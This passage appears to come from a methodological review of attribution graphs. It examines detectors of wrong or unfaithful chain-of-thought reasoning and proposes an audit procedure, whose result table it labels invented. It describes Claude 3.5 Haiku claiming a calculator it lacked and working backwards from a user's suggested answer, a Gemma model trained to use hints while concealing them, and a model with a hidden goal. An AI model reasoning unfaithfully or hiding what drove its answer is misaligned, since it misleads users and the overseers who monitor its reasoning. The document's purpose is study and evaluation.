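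The most important difference between the studies is which sources of noise they measured. The copying study repeated the search, so it could compare transfer between bands with transfer between two circuits for the same band. The study of task variants estimated its noise by resampling the test prompts, which leaves out variation between searches. Even a second circuit for the same variant might have fallen short of the first by more than the estimated noise. Some of the 86 one-way failures may therefore come from variation between searches, although a drop from 0.93 to 0.27 almost certainly doesn't.

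One-way failures may also come from differences in circuit size. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Under the rule used for the task variants, this might well count as a one-way failure. The researchers attribute the gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. When they repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. In the study of task variants, the circuits had the same number of connections, so size can't explain the one-way failures there.

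For ordinary paraphrases, the evidence so far mostly favours a shared mechanism. Feldhus and colleagues found that rewording an instruction changed circuits about as much as resampling the data did, although they measured overlap, not transfer. But there are exceptions. One of Venkatesh's counting prompts led a late layer to replace the right number with a wrong one, even though the prompts all had the same meaning. Franco and colleagues found that circuits for individual indirect object identification prompts fall into families that depend on the sentence template, though the templates differ in the order of the names as well as in wording.

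*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes Franco and colleagues' results as showing that the same attention head can keep its general role across templates while carrying entirely different internal signals. These transfer tests would miss that difference because they keep whatever the head computes on each prompt, so a circuit containing the head would pass on both templates. An attribution graph could show the difference, since it splits the activity into features. To test whether the difference matters, a researcher would have to transfer the features themselves. For the Dallas prompts, this means suppressing the Texas features found on the statement while the model answers the question, and checking whether "Austin" weakens as much as it does when the question's own Texas features are suppressed.

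## Judging claims that graphs reveal unfaithful reasoning or wrong answers

Some researchers claim that attribution graphs can reveal when a model has invented a calculation, made a wrong reasoning step, or given an explanation that doesn't match the computation behind its answer. These claims rest on differences between graphs, so they need the same controls as any other comparison. For example, wrong answers often come from longer and harder problems, and graphs also change with the length of the text. A difference between the graphs for right and wrong answers may therefore only reflect length.

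### One real calculation and two invented ones

Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples of written reasoning from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that the model actually computed the square root of 64. In the second, the problem required the cosine of 23423. The model wrote that it used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third, the problem required the same cosine, but the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the final answer, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave 0.8 as the cosine.

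The prompts differ in both wording and task, so comparing the three graphs would show little by itself. Tests within each example give better evidence. In the example with the suggested answer, suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggested answer, the reasoning about the cosine consistently ended at that answer, while the model always worked out the square root correctly, despite some second-guessing.

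Varying the user's suggested answer is enough to show, without a graph, that the cosine the model writes depends on that answer. The graph adds that the model gets the cosine by dividing the suggested answer by 5, and the interventions support this. The calculator example is weaker evidence because the graph is incomplete and could have missed a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about what they would find, and because the attention patterns were frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion at all.

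### Four automatic detectors

Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that hold across prompts and could be used in an automatic classifier. Several groups have since built similar detectors. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, look for wrong steps in written solutions. CIE-Scorer, the method in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, looks for unfaithful reasoning. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, classify answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, classify lines of computer code.

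None of the four papers reports how well text length, step position or the share of error nodes predicts the label on its own. Their other controls differ.

| Detector | Label | Control for vocabulary | Control for output confidence | Transfer to other data | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Correct step | Probe of word embeddings | Yes | Weak | Two examples |
| CIE-Scorer | Faithful reasoning, as judged by people | AI judge that reads the text | Yes | Mixed | None |
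| Guo and colleagues | Correct answer | None | Model's own yes-or-no verdict | Not reported | Changed attention on 667 questions |
| He and colleagues | Correct line of code | None | Yes | Weak | One detailed example |

### Wrong steps in written solutions

Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve arithmetic expressions, Boolean (true-or-false) expressions and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They traced a graph at the last token of each written step and reduced it to statistics such as the number of active features, the output's probability and entropy, the influence of feature and error nodes, and the graph's density. A classifier made of many small decision trees then used these statistics to predict whether the step was correct.

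The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Task | Steps that are wrong | Graph after the step | Graph before the step | Best output-confidence score | Best hidden-state method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
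| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The classifier clearly beats its baselines, but even the arithmetic result would be hard to use. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier also flags 37% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps, 12 of them wrong, it would flag about 11 wrong steps and 366 correct ones.

Zhao and colleagues controlled for output confidence and partly for vocabulary. Their hidden-state methods include probes trained on the average activity over each step. On two of the tasks, these probes did best on the token embeddings, which represent words without their context, but scored only 0.53 to 0.56. The words in a step, averaged this way, therefore predict little about whether the step is correct.

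However, the graph statistics retain information about the length of the text, which averaging removes. Each of the 32 transcoders keeps up to 128 features active per token, so the total number of active features is roughly proportional to the number of tokens so far. This total is also one of five predictive statistics that the paper highlights for GSM8K. Length could well be informative, because longer expressions are harder. The model's final answers were 95% correct for arithmetic expressions with three operators and 53% correct for those with ten. The classifier kept its lead among expressions with the same number of operators, so problem size can't explain all of that lead, but the position of a step within the solution still might.

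The graphs traced before a step are a useful control because they can't reflect words the model hasn't written yet. They keep most of the signal, which suggests that the classifier partly detects when an error is likely. The graphs traced after a step are limited in a different way, because once the model has written "7 * 14 = 98", a graph at the last token explains what the model writes next, not how it chose to multiply.

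The shape of the graph also matters less than the paper's emphasis on "structural fingerprints" suggests. For arithmetic, removing the statistics about shape lowered the AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those about influence and activation, including the influence of error nodes, lowered it to 0.883.

When Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on one task and tested it on another, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, and only one of the six train-test pairs beat the best output-confidence score. They conclude that errors leave different signatures in different tasks. But the classifier would also transfer poorly if it had learned surface cues specific to each task.

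The paper's interventions corrected two errors. In one, the model multiplied 7 by 14 when it should have added them, and setting a single multiplication feature to zero made it add. In the other, amplifying a multiplication feature fixed a mistake with a minus sign. These results show that the features affect which operation the model writes, but not that the classifier's statistics capture the cause of most errors. The paper reports no comparison with other features.

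### Comparing two graphs of the same reasoning

CIE-Scorer represents each sentence of the reasoning in two ways. For the internal version, it picks a few tokens where the model was uncertain and a different choice would have changed much of what followed. It traces a small attribution graph for these tokens, and a neural network turns the graph into a vector. The external version is the model's average activity over the sentence at layer 15. Both versions come from inside the model, although the paper presents the external one as the displayed reasoning.

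The method then builds two larger graphs in which each node is a sentence. Edges connect neighbouring sentences and sentences with similar vectors, so they don't represent attribution. The score is the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest cost of matching the two graphs:

min over π of Σ [α(A₁(i,j) − A₂(k,l))² + (1 − α)‖x₁(i) − x₂(k)‖²] π_ik π_jl.

Here π specifies how strongly each sentence in one graph matches each sentence in the other, A contains the edge weights, x contains the sentence vectors, and α sets the balance between edges and vectors. Training lowers the distance for reasoning labelled faithful and raises it for reasoning labelled unfaithful, so a larger distance for unfaithful reasoning counts as evidence only on new examples.

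CIE-Scorer detected unfaithful reasoning with 69% accuracy on questions from LogicQA and 78% on questions from TruthfulQA, about 10 points above the best earlier results. Its lead is smaller in F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful examples that are flagged. CIE-Scorer's F1 was 60.8 on LogicQA and 71.5 on TruthfulQA, compared with 59.4 and 67.3 for an AI judge that read only the text.

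The paper's text-based baselines lack a text classifier trained on the same labels. Human annotators assigned those labels from observable signs of unfaithfulness, so the text probably contains much of what a classifier needs to predict them. The number of sentences may matter too, because the edge weights from each sentence add up to 1. Longer reasoning therefore has smaller edge weights, which tends to shrink the part of the distance that compares edges.

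Removing the network that encodes the attribution graphs lowered the detector's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 78% to 67%, so the encoder helps. Replacing each sentence's graph with one from an unrelated sentence would test more directly whether the detector needs the correct graph.

A detector trained on TruthfulQA and tested on LogicQA kept 90% of the F1 achieved by training on LogicQA itself. A detector that calls every example unfaithful could score nearly as well. If 35% of examples were unfaithful, its F1 would be 52, which is 85% of CIE-Scorer's score on LogicQA. Transfer to or from AQuA, a set of algebra problems, was mostly below 50%.

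### Wrong answers from retrieved documents

Guo and colleagues traced answers that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave to questions requiring facts from several documents. They merged features at the same token position and layer into one node. For each of three data sets, they compared 500 graphs of correct answers with 500 of wrong ones. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and denser connections, and influence was less concentrated in a single node. They found similar differences in Qwen-3 8B.

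Several of these statistics depend on graph size. If a graph has N nodes with an average of d edges each, its density is d / (2(N − 1)). When d is 10, the density is 0.05 for 101 nodes and 0.025 for 201. The researchers retrieved a fixed amount of text for each question, which limits this problem, but the questions and written reasoning still vary in length. Their classifier also adds up values over all the nodes, so its output can depend directly on graph size.

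The classifier was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its answer was right. This comparison is weak because the classifier was trained on 500 labelled graphs per data set, while the self-assessment used none. A classifier trained on the lengths of the question and answer would have been a fairer baseline.

Their intervention is broader than those in the other papers. In a set of 667 questions with both relevant and distracting documents, the question tokens influenced one another more strongly when the model answered correctly. The researchers strengthened attention among question tokens in early layers, weakened early attention to the documents, and strengthened the link between the question and the generated text in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 questions. This supports the idea that the model relied too much on the documents.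 But they don't report comparing this with any other reweighting of attention, or checking whether the intervention made the graphs look more like those of correct answers.

### Wrong lines of code

He et al. used almost the same statistics as Zhao et al. to classify lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B-it. The AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, while the best baselines scored 0.51 to 0.59. The baselines measured the model's confidence and changes in its hidden states, but not the line's position.

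Position is a serious problem here because GPT-4o, which labelled the code, was instructed to mark any line that violated the task as wrong, along with every line after it. Suppose half of all ten-line programs are correct, and the first violation in the others is equally likely on any line. Ranking lines by line number alone would then give an AUROC of 0.71, or 0.83 if every program had an error. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first wrong step, partly because people often disagreed about how to label later steps.

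The number of active features, which grows with the length of the code so far, differed clearly between correct and wrong lines. The classifier's score also rose from about 0.80 to 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He and colleagues interpret this as an advantage on complex code, but longer programs are also more likely to contain an error, which makes line number a better predictor. The published results can't show which explanation is right.

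Classifiers trained on one programming language scored only 0.53 to 0.62 on the others, losing most of their advantage, though the paper describes this as robust generalisation. In the intervention it reports in detail, suppressing one feature changed a faulty line of a binary search from "high = mid" to "high = mid - 1". This fixes the bug, but one success without a control feature is weak evidence about the classifier.

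### When the transcoder doesn't fit the model

Comparing a model before and after further training adds another risk. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to use answer hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. Its accuracy was 98% with hints and 38% without. They then applied cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model to the retrained model and treated poor reconstruction as a sign of new computation, which they found mainly in layers 20 to 23.

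Poor reconstruction shows that the model's activity has moved away from what the transcoder learned, but not why. Singhal and Kumar report that their method couldn't distinguish hint-reading from harmless format changes. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change caused by the training.

The new answer format also undermines some of the paper's other conclusions. Reconstruction changes for correct and wrong hints were correlated at 0.971, which the paper takes as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content. But the format would change in both conditions, which could produce the same correlation. The paper also identifies two features that were active on every tested prompt and never in the original model as candidates for the hiding mechanism, but these could be responding to the new format. A useful control would be a copy of the original model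 trained to answer in the same format without hints.

Friedman and Song's graphs of edited models suggest that attribution graphs have the same weakness. The mismatch isn't always severe. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries trained on a base model also reconstructed its instruction-tuned version well. Still, training a new transcoder is safer, as Lindsey and colleagues did for a model with a hidden goal. They also tested the effect of format. A feature connected with that goal was active on all 100 short prompts when they were laid out as a dialogue, but on only one of them without that layout.

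### What counts as unfaithful

Three of the four detectors predict whether something is correct, although Guo and colleagues call wrong answers "unfaithful". Detecting errors isn't the same as detecting unfaithful reasoning, because a model can accurately report a calculation it got wrong, or give a correct answer with invented working.

Many studies of faithfulness add a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and label the model's reasoning unfaithful if it switches to B without mentioning the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation runs in parallel across many components, so any short written account has to leave something out.

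One study applied the hint test to three small models, and the test labelled at least 80% of the cases unfaithful, in line with earlier work. Other tests of the same reasoning often disagreed. In at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct examples that could be checked, making the model unlearn a written step changed its answer, which showed that the step had affected the answer. Reasoning written in response to a professor's hint still had a significant effect on the probability of the hinted answer when it was inserted after the question without the hint, so the written reasoning wasn't merely an afterthought.

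One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 13% chance of a mention in each attempt would be enough to produce an 89% chance of at least one (1 − 0.87¹⁶). At that rate, someone who read a single answer would usually see no mention of the professor.

Researchers who use hint tests, such as Turpin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, can reply that an explanation is a poor basis for monitoring if it omits the factor that decided the answer. Some of Zaman and Srivastava's own results support this reply. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares, further attempts hardly ever produced a mention of it. Zaman and Srivastava accept that incompleteness doesn't explain these cases, and they regard the hint test as a useful measure of what models report.

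Reasoning can also affect the answer and still misrepresent how the model got a result. In Anthropic's cosine example, the written 0.8 leads to the final answer of 4, but the text falsely presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission alone doesn't establish this kind of unfaithfulness. Labels should distinguish reasoning that omits an influence from reasoning that makes a false claim about how the model got a result. A graph can help test whether a claim of this kind is false.

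### Auditing a detector

Suppose a researcher claims that attribution graphs reveal wrong steps in arithmetic. The following audit would test that claim.

1. **Check the labels.** People label a sample of steps without seeing the graphs or the detector's scores. The researcher discards everything after the first wrong step and keeps all steps from one problem together, in either the training data or the test data.

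2. **Predict the label from the text.** The researcher trains the same kind of classifier on the length of the text so far, the step's number and length, the operations and the words. If the answer's position varies, that goes in too, since Garcia showed how much it can matter.

3. **Add information in stages.** Output probabilities come next, then hidden states, then the share of error nodes, and finally the rest of the graph. The invented results below show why the order matters.

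| Information available to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length and position | 0.74 |
| Words and operations added | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities and hidden states added | 0.85 |
| Share of error nodes added | 0.86 |
| Rest of the graph added | 0.88 |

The full detector scores 0.38 above chance, but the interpretable part of the graph adds only 0.02. Resampling whole problems shows whether even that gain is reliable.

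4. **Compare matched steps.** The researcher pairs each wrong step with a correct one that has the same position, length and operation. The detector should still give the wrong step a higher score in clearly more than half of the pairs. Matched paraphrases of the correct steps should leave its scores nearly unchanged.

5. **Test other tasks without retraining.** Success on word problems would support a general sign of error. Failure would limit the claim to the original task, and the researcher would have to rule out cues specific to that task.

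6. **Intervene on new examples.** From the graphs, the researcher picks features that should cause a certain kind of error, such as multiplying too early, and fixes the strength of the intervention. The test uses at least 100 wrong steps and 100 correct ones that the detector has never seen. It compares the chosen features with random ones from the same layers, and with features picked for their labels alone. The chosen features should correct more wrong steps than either control does, without spoiling more of the correct ones.
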